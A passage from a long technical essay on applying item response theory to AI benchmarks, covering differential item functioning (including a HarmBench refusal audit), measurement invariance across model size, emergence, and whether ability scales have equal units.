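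This works only if most items have not leaked. If eight of the ten had leaked, the other two would look like the exceptions, and purification might drop them instead. If all ten had leaked, no item would stand out and group A would appear more able. DIF tests detect an advantage on some items relative to the rest, so finding a leak that affects every item requires anchor items from outside the test, such as unpublished tasks.

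Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used anchors to compare translations of the same questions. They gave about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters maths word problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They aligned the scales on these anchors, then measured how far each remaining item's difficulty differed from its English version's. They traced the differences between languages to particular items whose difficulty shifted in translation, not to a general effect of each language. Testers who translate a dangerous capability test therefore can't assume that the tasks keep their difficulties, even after allowing for models being weaker overall in some languages.

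### The HarmBench audit

In October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues applied the Mantel-Haenszel test to HarmBench, which measures refusal of harmful requests. Their paper, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, uses the results of 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Two language models had judged every reply on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks. Three other refusal tests on the leaderboard were too easy to be useful, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, compared with 67% on HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues analysed 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario (contextual requests), and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

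They first checked whether a single trait could explain the results. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several item response models to the rest, and measured how well each one predicted the hidden responses. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the item response model assigned to the actual response. The last column converts each log-loss into a typical (geometric mean) value of p.

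| Item response model | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, any item can draw on any trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Two-parameter, one trait per type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, one trait per subject | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

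The version with three traits beat the best single-trait version in each of five random splits of the data. The gain was moderate, at about five percentage points of typical probability, and the figure of 0.470 exaggerates it. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. It fitted them much worse, probably because the fitting procedure failed to find good parameter values.

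Refusing direct requests and refusing contextual ones were closely related traits, with a correlation of 0.79. Copyright was less closely related to either, correlating at 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Copyright doesn't explain the whole result, because separating direct from contextual requests still improved the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278 when the copyright items were removed.

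To test for differential item functioning (DIF), the researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three bands of refusal ability. The two groups had similar average pass rates, 87% and 89%. To set a cutoff, the researchers simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recorded the most extreme odds ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its odds ratio was more extreme than 95% of these, which leaves about a 5% chance of falsely flagging at least one item in the set.

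With models matched on a single HarmBench ability, this cutoff flagged 13 of the 398 items. With models matched separately on each of the three types of request, it flagged one. A logistic regression flagged 17 items with the single ability and two with the three. Most of the flags thus came from treating different kinds of refusal as one trait. With a separate trait for each of seven subjects, the Mantel-Haenszel test still flagged two of the 67 cybercrime items, and the regression flagged four.

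Some smaller differences between the developers probably remain. A less strict cutoff, applied to each item separately, should flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance, but it flagged 94 when models were matched on the single ability and 50 when they were matched on the three. Matching on narrower abilities can also hide real differences, because each ability is estimated from the same items that the test is checking. If one developer's models had an unfair advantage on most copyright items, that advantage would raise their estimated copyright ability.

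Stewart and colleagues also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. The closed models passed 78% of items on average and the open ones 51%. Despite this large difference, the strict cutoff flagged no items for DIF.

The small groups limit all these results. The eleven Anthropic models were split across three bands, an average of fewer than four per band, and models from one developer are not independent of each other. The regression had no product term, so it could detect only uniform DIF. Stewart and colleagues also did not purify the matching score. If they matched on abilities from the poorly fitting two-parameter model, bad matching could also explain some of the original 13 flags.

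### Near-tied models from different families

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026) covers far more models. It uses five general benchmarks with 1,823 to 5,000 models each, all from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Zheng and Yang asked whether a benchmark would rank the models in the same order if it contained only the items with the least DIF between families.

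They split the models' uploaders into two halves. Using one half's models, they estimated ability on many traits (8 to 128, depending on the benchmark) without looking at family labels. They then measured how much each family's results on an item differed from what those abilities predicted. Within each group of items with similar subjects and difficulty, they kept the 50% with the least DIF, and they repeated the process for three rounds of purification. They used the selected items to rank the other half's models, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

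The overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families switching order. But pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other switched much more often. As a control, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random selections of the same number of items, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Near-tied pairs reversed, random items (median) |
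|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the order of two nearly tied models were random, about half of such pairs would switch order. On MMLU-Pro, close to half did, so a one-point lead over a model from another family is very weak evidence of greater ability. This matters if a developer argues that its new model is no more dangerous than a rival's because it scores slightly lower on the same test.

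Family differences explain only part of the effect, because near-tied models from the same family also switched more often than under random selection, by about 10 percentage points on the four affected benchmarks. When Zheng and Yang estimated abilities with a different method, the excess over random selection on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points, but the effect remained significant on all four benchmarks.

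No family gained consistently from the low-DIF items. Zheng and Yang also had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls, without telling the models which items were which. No type of content reliably distinguished the two sets. The differences between families on particular items recurred across the two halves, so they are reproducible, but their cause is unknown.

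### Causes that matter for dangerous tasks

The most obvious cause is contamination, where test material has ended up in the training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists contamination and formatting quirks among the influences on a score that are unrelated to the intended capability. Human exams have the same problem when questions circulate among candidates, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes how exam designers limit the number of times each question appears. Security challenges are especially prone to contamination because people often publish solutions to them. If a leak makes a task of difficulty 4 two logits easier, a model of ability 2 will pass it 50% of the time instead of 12%. The model will then seem to have reached the onset of the dangerous capability, even though it could not carry out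 a similar attack on a new target.

Safety training has the opposite effect. A model that refuses some dangerous-looking tasks will do worse on them than an equally able model that doesn't, which makes onset appear too late. The DIF is non-uniform, because refusals lower strong models' scores the most. Testers could detect it by matching models on harmless tasks that need the same skills, then comparing strict and permissive models on the dangerous ones. They could use a refusal benchmark to sort models into these two groups. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so either test would sort the models in much the same way.

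Tools and scaffolds can also favour some models. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Most models appeared with only one scaffold, which makes the effects of model and scaffold hard to separate. In the 35 runs with enough overlap to separate them, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular combination for 5%. These shares are imprecise, and the scaffold's could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that scaffold and 38% to 39% with two others.

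Bulut's analysis gives each run one ability for all tasks, so it measures overall advantages rather than DIF. Tools cause DIF when they help with only some tasks. A debugger, for instance, would help a model exploit a flaw in a compiled program but not break a cipher. If only one developer's models had a debugger, they would do better on the compiled-program tasks than other models with the same total score.

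### When the difference is a second ability

Apparent DIF may instead reflect a real ability that the matching score doesn't capture. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated the demands of 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. They found that many benchmarks demand abilities other than those their designers meant to test. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 61.8% on a set of olympiad maths problems and 59.1% on GPQA, a science test. GPQA demanded less reasoning than the maths problems but, unlike them, required scientific knowledge.

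Zhou and colleagues also found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while its reasoning improves if it works through problems step by step. Suppose testers use total scores on a test of both knowledge and reasoning to match large models that don't reason this way with small ones that do. The large models will do better than expected on the knowledge questions and worse on the reasoning questions. A DIF test could flag both kinds of question, even though no question is defective and no model has cheated.

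School tests show the same pattern. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 questions. Many of the words associated with DIF reflected minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. The HarmBench flags fit this explanation, since most disappeared after matching on narrower abilities. The explanation is harder to apply to Zheng and Yang's results, because they had already adjusted for up to 128 traits. They acknowledge, however, that other differences in ability may remain.

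Matching on more traits can't settle the question by itself. If a group of models has seen the answers to twenty challenges, those challenges will behave as if they measured a separate trait, and matching on that trait will make the DIF disappear. Testers have to ask whether the advantage would help in a real attack. Skill with compiled programs would help, even if only one developer's models have it, but a memorised solution would not help against a new target. An advantage from a debugger is real if an attacker could also give the model one. Lower scores caused by refusals are not reassuring if an attacker could bypass the refusals.

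Testers can also investigate the cause directly by running the same AI model again under changed conditions. They can give every model the same tools, test a version without refusal training, or rewrite a challenge so that the published solution no longer works. These comparisons need many attempts but not hundreds of models. If memorisation has raised a model's pass rate from 40% to 80%, thirty attempts at each version of the challenge would usually reveal it. A lower pass rate on the rewritten version might also mean that it is harder, so testers should run both versions on models trained before the solution appeared.

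## Testing whether a scale keeps its meaning as models grow

A DIF test checks one task at a time. Measurement invariance holds when a whole test relates to ability in the same way in every group compared. If it fails between small and large models, the same ability estimate means different things for the two groups, and a trend line through both mixes two quantities.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition, which Meredith published in 1993:

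F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ).

X is the set of results, θ is ability, g is the group, and F gives the probabilities of the possible results. If two models have equal ability, knowing that one is small and the other large should not help predict which tasks they pass. The groups may still differ in average ability.

### Same structure, same slopes, same difficulties

Researchers usually test for invariance in three stages, each stricter than the last.

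| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What testers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks draw on which traits | The structure of the abilities, but no numbers |
| Metric | Also the slopes (discriminations) | How strongly ability is related to other things, such as compute |
| Scalar | Also the difficulties | Average ability |

Even the lowest level of invariance can fail. Among small models, scores on exam questions and command-line tasks may both depend mainly on how well a model follows instructions. Large models all follow instructions well, so differences in their scores on the same tasks may reflect two separate skills.

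At the metric level, an extra logit of ability has the same effect on the odds in both groups, but the zero point may differ, so a small and a large model with the same estimate may differ in ability. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires the third level before comparing the average scores of people and language models, and adds that comparisons between several models or versions may need it too. Such comparisons are common. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), for example, sorts models into small, medium and large by parameter count and compares each group's average score.

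Each stage adds constraints, and testers check how much worse the fit becomes. One measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, uses a common rule under which a stage passes if the CFI and two similar measures change by no more than 0.01. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), researchers had a language model simulate men and women filling in a questionnaire. The CFI was 0.954 with the same structure, 0.953 with equal slopes and 0.932 with equal intercepts, which are the questionnaire's equivalent of difficulties. The last drop is about twice what the rule allows, so a difference in average scores between the simulated men and women would be hard to interpret.

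If only a few tasks fail the invariance test, a condition called partial invariance, testers can still compare the groups' average abilities by giving those tasks separate difficulties in each group and keeping the rest equal. Suppose ten tasks have a difficulty of 2, but two of them are three logits easier for large models. A large model with a true ability of 2 should pass 5.9 tasks on average instead of 5. Scoring it as if all ten difficulties were equal would overestimate its ability by about 0.37 logits. Giving the two tasks their own difficulties for large models removes this error.

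### A procedure for small and large models

Applied to model scale, the test has five steps.

1. Testers divide the AI models into groups by training compute or parameter count.
2. They choose anchor items, such as unpublished, harmless tasks that need related skills.
3. They fit the response formula twice, once with every task's difficulty equal across groups and once with only the anchors' difficulties equal. They can do the same for the slopes.
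4. They compare the two fits. If freeing ten difficulties raises the log-likelihood from −1,250 to −1,238, twice the gain is 24. This exceeds 18.3, the 5% cutoff for ten extra parameters, so at least some of the difficulties differ.
5. They find the tasks responsible and re-estimate every model's ability without them.

School testers often discard an item whose difficulty differs between groups. In tests of dangerous capabilities, such a task may be the most important finding, so testers should leave it out of the ability estimate but report its difficulty for each group of models.

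Splitting the models by ability instead of size would only check whether a curve of the assumed shape fits the whole range of ability. Ability determines the group in such a split, so Meredith's equation holds automatically. When developers keep model sizes secret, researchers can instead use a mixture model to look for subgroups that respond differently, without defining them beforehand. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests this approach for language models.

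### Emergence as a change in difficulty

Invariance gives a way to separate a jump on one task from a general rise in ability. Suppose the anchors put a group of small models at ability 1 and a group of large ones at ability 3. The small models pass a dangerous task 4.7% of the time, which in the Rasch model means a difficulty of 4. If the difficulty stayed the same, the large models would pass 27% of the time. In fact they pass 73% of the time, so for them the difficulty is only 2. In general,

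change in log-odds = change in ability − change in difficulty.

Here the log-odds rose by 4 logits, from −3 to 1. General ability accounts for two of those logits, and the other two are specific to the task. A steady rise in general ability can't explain the task-specific increase, so that increase is evidence of emergence. However, a leaked solution or a new tool could also produce it.

Pass/fail scoring of a long task can also mimic this pattern. In the 32-step attack described earlier, a model with 90% success per step finishes 3.4% of the time, and one with 98% finishes 52% of the time. If every step follows the Rasch formula, the second model is 1.7 logits more able, but its log-odds of finishing are 3.4 logits higher. A Rasch analysis of whether each attempt finished would therefore make the attack look 1.7 logits easier for the second model, even though no step had become easier. Testers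 should analyse the steps instead, or at least fit a separate slope for the task.

But a free slope creates a problem if the groups don't overlap in ability. A task with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5 for everyone also gives pass rates of 4.7% at ability 1 and 73% at ability 3. The two explanations differ only in the pass rates they imply for small and large models of equal ability.

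| Size | Ability | Same steep curve for all models | Difficulty drops from 4 to 2 in large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Small | 2 | 27% | 12% |
| Large | 2 | 27% | 50% |
| Large | 3 | 73% | 73% |

Models like those in the middle rows are scarce because ability usually rises with size. Testers can produce them by training small models for longer and saving large ones early in training, much as Du and colleagues did to compare models at equal loss. They would need several model families at each size, because models of the same size and overall score can still differ. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose totals differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, although one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

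Frontier models are hard even to sort into size groups. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined a public leaderboard where most parameter counts are unpublished, and used release date instead. Release date explained about half the variation in the main ability factor (R² = 0.505), so grouping by date has much the same problem as grouping by size.

U-shaped items cause a different failure. In the invented example based on Wu and Lo's work, five generations of models answered hard questions correctly with probabilities of 25%, 10%, 18%, 30% and 55%. Suppose each generation is one logit more able than the last. A straight line fitted to the log-odds has a slope of −0.21 for the first three generations, 0.86 for the last three and 0.39 for all five. The line for all five gives the last generation a probability of about 43% instead of 55%.

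The usual formulas don't allow negative slopes. Dhar and colleagues, for instance, required every slope to be positive. Testers who fitted such a formula to only the first three generations would get a slope close to zero for these questions, and might discard them as defective just before performance on them began to rise. Yet U-shaped questions don't necessarily violate Meredith's definition, since small and large models of equal ability could have the same pass rate.

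### Evidence from questionnaires and translations

No published study appears to have tested measurement invariance across model size for dangerous capabilities, or even for ordinary benchmarks. Researchers have tested it between people and language models, and between translations of the same questions.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a personality questionnaire in which some statements described a trait and others its opposite. The researchers reversed the scores for the opposite statements, so a consistent person should score about the same on both kinds. Among more than a million people, the average gap between the two scores was close to zero. The language models' gaps ranged from 0.6 points (GPT-4) to 1.5 points on a five-point scale, because the models tended to agree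 with statements regardless of content.

For the second questionnaire, the researchers told each model to answer as 100 different personas. People's answers to this questionnaire separate clearly into five traits, but no model's answers did. Invariance therefore failed at the configural level, and comparing average scores would have had no clear meaning.

More recent results are mixed. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models answer as particular people. When the prompts gave only those people's demographics, the items grouped as they did in human answers for Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b, but matching the human grouping required removing at least one item for DeepSeek V4-Flash and several for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The results changed when the prompts gave other information about the people. Configural invariance with humans therefore seems to depend on the model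 and the prompt, which is a reason to check it between AI models too.

Some checks are also too easy to pass. Tucker's φ measures how similar two groups' loadings are (a loading is the strength of an item's link to a trait). For loadings x and y,

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²).

If the loadings are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in one group and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the other, φ is 0.90 even though the order is reversed. A common rule treats a φ of 0.85 or more as showing an identical structure. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a comparison of human and simulated survey answers in Lithuanian, 10 of 37 models had a φ on one questionnaire that was no higher than shuffled items could produce, even where it passed 0.85. Nearly all AI benchmark scores rise together, so a high φ between small and large models would mean little without a shuffled comparison.

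The translation study by Dhar and colleagues is closer to capability testing. They measured how consistently the maths problems ranked across languages, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.54 for difficulty in the Rasch model but only 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model. Within a language, estimates from separate halves of the set of models agreed strongly, so noise is unlikely to explain the 0.19.

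After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, Dhar and colleagues found that even item difficulties shifted significantly from English, in an average of 48% of the maths items they tested and 32% of the MMLU items. These figures come from Rasch fits, which assume equal slopes, so some apparent shifts in difficulty may be differences in slope. The researchers could not test the slopes item by item because they found no set of items with stable slopes to use as anchors.

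Results can also vary between translations even when the questions are no harder in one language than in the other. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports results for four models on 433 questions in Persian and English. Each model got 14% to 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, but only five questions shifted in the same direction for at least three of the models. A question that is harder in one language should be harder for most models, so most of the changes were specific to a model or due to chance.

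### Separating scale from capability

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) asked whether the main ability that factor analysis finds in benchmark scores is just model size. Construct validity means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. He used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

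Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model" in which model size influences several abilities, which determine the scores. He also converted the scores to a logistic scale. Three main factors replaced the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The third appeared mostly in the largest models and involved tasks with several reasoning steps.

He concluded that the dominant factor had been a proxy for model size. But switching to the logistic scale without using any information about size gave nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the switch itself seems to have removed the dominant factor. A factor that correlates with size could also still be a real ability, since an ability may improve as models grow.

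Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity (AIC and BIC) but worsened others, including the CFI. Kearns also fitted a relationship to the lower four-fifths of scores on each group of tasks and tested how well it predicted the top fifth. His method had a lower average error than one based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't significant, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 groups of tasks.

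The structured model lets size affect the scores only through the abilities, so it assumes that each task is equally difficult at every size. Researchers could test this assumption by adding a direct effect of size on each task. If larger models did better on a task than their abilities predicted, the direct effect would be positive. This test of invariance would not require sorting the models into size groups, but it would still need small and large models of similar ability.

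Zhu's results also suggest that the main factor is more than a proxy for scale or time. It accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation on the frontier leaderboard, and removing the trend over time lowered that share by only 14.9 percentage points. The analysis covered 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model at different reasoning settings.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a study across model sizes. It uses data from over 4,000 models to estimate how a general ability changes with parameter count, allowing for differences between architectures and contributors. The relationship had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for raw scores. At 0.53, the variance of the size effect across contexts is almost as large as the square of the average effect. The higher reliability supports using latent ability to study the effects of model size,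 but a stable average trend doesn't show that individual tasks keep their difficulty.

### Too few unrelated models

Even a large change in difficulty is hard to detect with few models. In the earlier example, the dangerous task became two logits easier for large models. With one attempt per model, testers would need about 50 unrelated models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this change, even if they knew every model's ability exactly. Testers could measure each model better with more attempts, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated runs of one model as separate participants makes results look more precise than they are.

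Frontier models are also closely related. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming in a game engine, covers 13 models from four families. About 76% of the variance in ability was between families, compared with 25% when the researchers shuffled the family labels. Because models within a family are so similar, the 13 models give about as much information on average ability as five unrelated ones. Related models also tend to choose similar answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 models, 93 of which had a relative in the sample. For 56 of those 93, the most similar model was a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

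Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many of them are built on very few pretrained models, as Sühr and colleagues pointed out in 2026. If one large base model acquires a skill, hundreds of modified copies may have it too, and an analysis that treats them as independent would count one jump in ability hundreds of times. Testers should therefore resample whole families (a base model and its modified copies) when they calculate uncertainty.

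Developers could get better evidence by training a series of models with the same data at every size and several random seeds. They could also give every model the same extra practice before the test, which Sühr and colleagues recommend to make models comparable. If a task then stopped being unexpectedly easy for the large models, familiarity with that kind of task would be the more likely explanation. For dangerous capabilities, the practice would have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills, so that testing did not create the capability.

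## Whether equal steps on an ability scale are equal gains in capability

An ability scale can measure the same thing in small and large models and still have unequal units, so that the step from 1 to 2 is a different gain in capability from the step from 4 to 5. When we call an onset smooth or sudden, we compare the sizes of steps, for example by saying that the latest model gained more than the one before it. That comparison has no clear meaning if the units are unequal.

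### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, and any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Users can move its zero and change its unit (y = mx + c, with m above 0), but a nonlinear change would not keep equal differences equal. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. Two hours are therefore twice as long as one hour, while 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C because zero on the Celsius scale doesn't mean an absence of heat.

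An ordinal scale is enough to say that model B is more capable than model A. Saying that progress sped up requires an interval scale, and saying that B is twice as capable as A requires a ratio scale.

Item response models don't settle which kind of scale ability has. In the Rasch model, write ξ = exp(θ) and δ = exp(b). The formula for the chance of a pass then becomes

P = ξ / (ξ + δ).

The table shows six generations of models on both scales, with their pass rates on a task of difficulty b = 4.

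| Generation | θ | ξ = exp(θ) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 4 | 3 | 20.1 | 27% |
| 5 | 4 | 54.6 | 50% |
| 6 | 5 | 148.4 | 73% |

Ability rises in a straight line on the first scale and exponentially on the second, where the last step makes up 64% of the total rise. The models have the same order and the same predicted pass rates on both scales, so test results cannot be evidence for one scale over the other. The same is true of any scale x = g(θ) where g is an increasing function, because analysts can rewrite each item curve P(θ) as P(g⁻¹(x)).

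The pass rate in the last column is also a relabelling of this kind, so the steady growth in ability that can explain a jump in the pass rate is steady only when measured in logits. Logits are easy to interpret in terms of odds, but so is ξ, because doubling ξ doubles the odds of success on every task.

### Lewis's argument

Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) extended this problem to all the common measures of AI progress. Lewis began with two graphs that seem to disagree. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizons rise exponentially. He argues that the graphs show essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, because the logarithm of a model's horizon is almost linear in its raw score on METR's tasks. Each extra 6 percentage points in raw score corresponds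 to about one doubling of the horizon.

Neither axis obviously measures capability. In the figures Lewis used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability in equal units, this single version update would have been a larger gain than all the progress before it. Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. This is a judgment about plausibility, and he concedes that human intuition may work on a logarithmic scale, as hearing does with loudness.

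The intervals on the ECI come from the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability. With a logistic curve of slope 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at the ends, which fitted about equally well (R² values of 0.864 and 0.868). With the straight line, the second rise is 1.65 times the first, rather than twice.

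Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the index as a whole, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks alone. It is more serious near zero, where onset begins. A rise from 2% to 5% is almost as large as one from 27% to 50% on the logistic curve, but only about an eighth as large on the straight line. Whether the first few successes at a dangerous task count as a big step therefore depends heavily on the assumed curve. Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. For example, chess ratings moved from a normal to a logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Lewis thinks AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for such a check.

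His larger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate current models, so the tests change along with what they measure. If capability growth slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores on the new benchmarks would still rise quickly. An item response model can distinguish this from steady progress, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. School testers face the same problem when they combine tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, the scale stretches or shrinks as children get older, and there is little evidence for which result is right.

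Mokken scaling drops the assumption that all items' response curves have the same shape. It requires that one trait explain the results and that more ability never lower the chance of passing an item. Any increasing transformation of the ability scale meets these conditions equally well, so they determine only the order of the models.

Intervals can also be lost when each task has a strict threshold, so that every model above it always passes and every model below it always fails, a point Lewis takes from the psychologist Joel Michell. The results then rank the models but don't show how far apart they are. The small, medium and large models in the first invented example, which passed one, two and three of four tasks, fit this pattern. Distances in logits come from models that sometimes pass and sometimes fail the same kind of task.

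Testers could instead choose tasks with equal discrimination, so that the Rasch model holds and a one-logit gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Lewis grants that this gives an interval scale, but only for success on those tasks. Equal gains in the log-odds of answering maths questions correctly needn't be equal gains in mathematical ability, or in the ability to do harm.

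### Which conclusions need equal units

Much of what safety testers want to know doesn't depend on intervals.

| Claim | Does it survive any relabelling that keeps the order? |
|---|---|
| One model is more able than another | Yes |
| A model passes a particular attack task 30% of the time | Yes |
| A task is easier for one group of models at equal ability | Yes |
| One developer covered the same stretch of the scale in half the time | Yes |
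| The latest model was a bigger jump than the one before | No |
| Progress sped up | No |
| Capability is growing exponentially | No |

Testers can also describe suddenness without an ability scale by using time or compute, which are measured in equal units. They might report that the pass rate on a simulated attack rose from 5% to 50% in four months, or with a tenfold increase in compute. The number of months shows how long defenders had to react, but neither measure shows how much the underlying ability grew.

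Equal increases in a pass rate can still matter by different amounts. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never fails, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which could be transformative at any success rate. An attacker who can retry unnoticed is closer to the second case, so a rise from 0% to 2% may matter more than one from 50% to 80%.

Some readers thought Lewis's standard too strict. One commenter replied that temperature scales are also partly conventional, since a chemist might prefer one on which 300 K is double 290 K. Engineers get around this by building models that predict the outcomes they need from the quantities they can measure. The reply weakens the demand for one true scale, but it supports Lewis's advice to ask specific questions. The commenter's example of such a question was how likely a model is to enable a bioterrorist to produce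 a new virus. Another commenter runs a panel that estimates how close AI is to a defined threshold. The panel's answers are probabilities, but the commenter admitted that the choice of threshold raises the same problem of validity.

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, because people care about money directly. For cyber risk, he suggests looking at indicators such as incidents and insurance premiums. Such figures would usually rise only after the onset of a dangerous capability. Extrapolating them is also unsafe. One commenter noted that Anthropic's revenue, on its current trend, would equal the rest of world output in about three years.

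### The acceleration of 2024

The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 depends on equal steps on the scale being equal gains in capability. Epoch AI supported the claim by comparing how well straight and bending trends predict unseen data, but which trend fits best also depends on the scale, because a trend that is straight in θ bends in exp(θ).

Lewis proposes that the tests caused at least part of the acceleration. Developers introduced reasoning models at about the same time as test designers released many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's task set has a similar division between its easiest quarter, which is mostly single actions, and the rest, which is mostly longer tasks. Raw scores begin to climb faster once they reach about 25%. On tasks that require a chain of successes,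 small differences in success per step produce large differences in overall success, as in the 32-step attack. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon are distorted in the same way, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The ECI formula accounts for each benchmark's slope, so steeper slopes alone don't exaggerate progress. Lewis's explanation also requires that the new benchmarks shifted the index towards skills at which reasoning models are unusually good, and he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

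Comparing developers offers a partial test. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist reports that the 2024 acceleration on the ECI came from OpenAI's models and was not visible for Anthropic's. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025. A purely numerical artefact at a fixed point on the scale should bend the trend of every developer whose models pass that point, so the different dates count against that explanation. They are weaker evidence against a tilt towards reasoning, which would favour each developer when its models improved at reasoning. The data for single developers are also sparse.

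### Equal accuracy, different ability

Even the order of models can depend on how analysts define capability. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that every evaluation assumes a theory of capability, usually without stating it. An average score assumes classical test theory, in which the observed score is a true score plus random error and all questions are equally informative. Under item response theory, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if the questions they miss differ in discrimination.

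A model with lower accuracy can receive a higher ability estimate. Suppose a test has four tasks of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. A model that passes only the two high-discrimination tasks scores 50% and has an estimated ability of 0.86. A model that passes both low-discrimination tasks and one high-discrimination task scores 75%, but its estimated ability is only 0.24. Analysts therefore have to choose how to weight the tasks even if they use the scale only to rank models and not to measure the gaps between them.

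Jo and Wilson also describe cognitive diagnostic models, which replace the ability scale with a list of skills that an AI model has or lacks. In one version, an AI model with all the skills a task requires fails only through a slip, and one missing any of them passes only by a lucky guess. If slips happen 10% of the time and lucky guesses 1%, acquiring the last skill raises the pass rate from 1% to 90%. Under this theory, the ability to do a task always appears suddenly. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the theories is best, and they ask evaluators to state which one they are using and why.

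### Pretraining loss as an alternative

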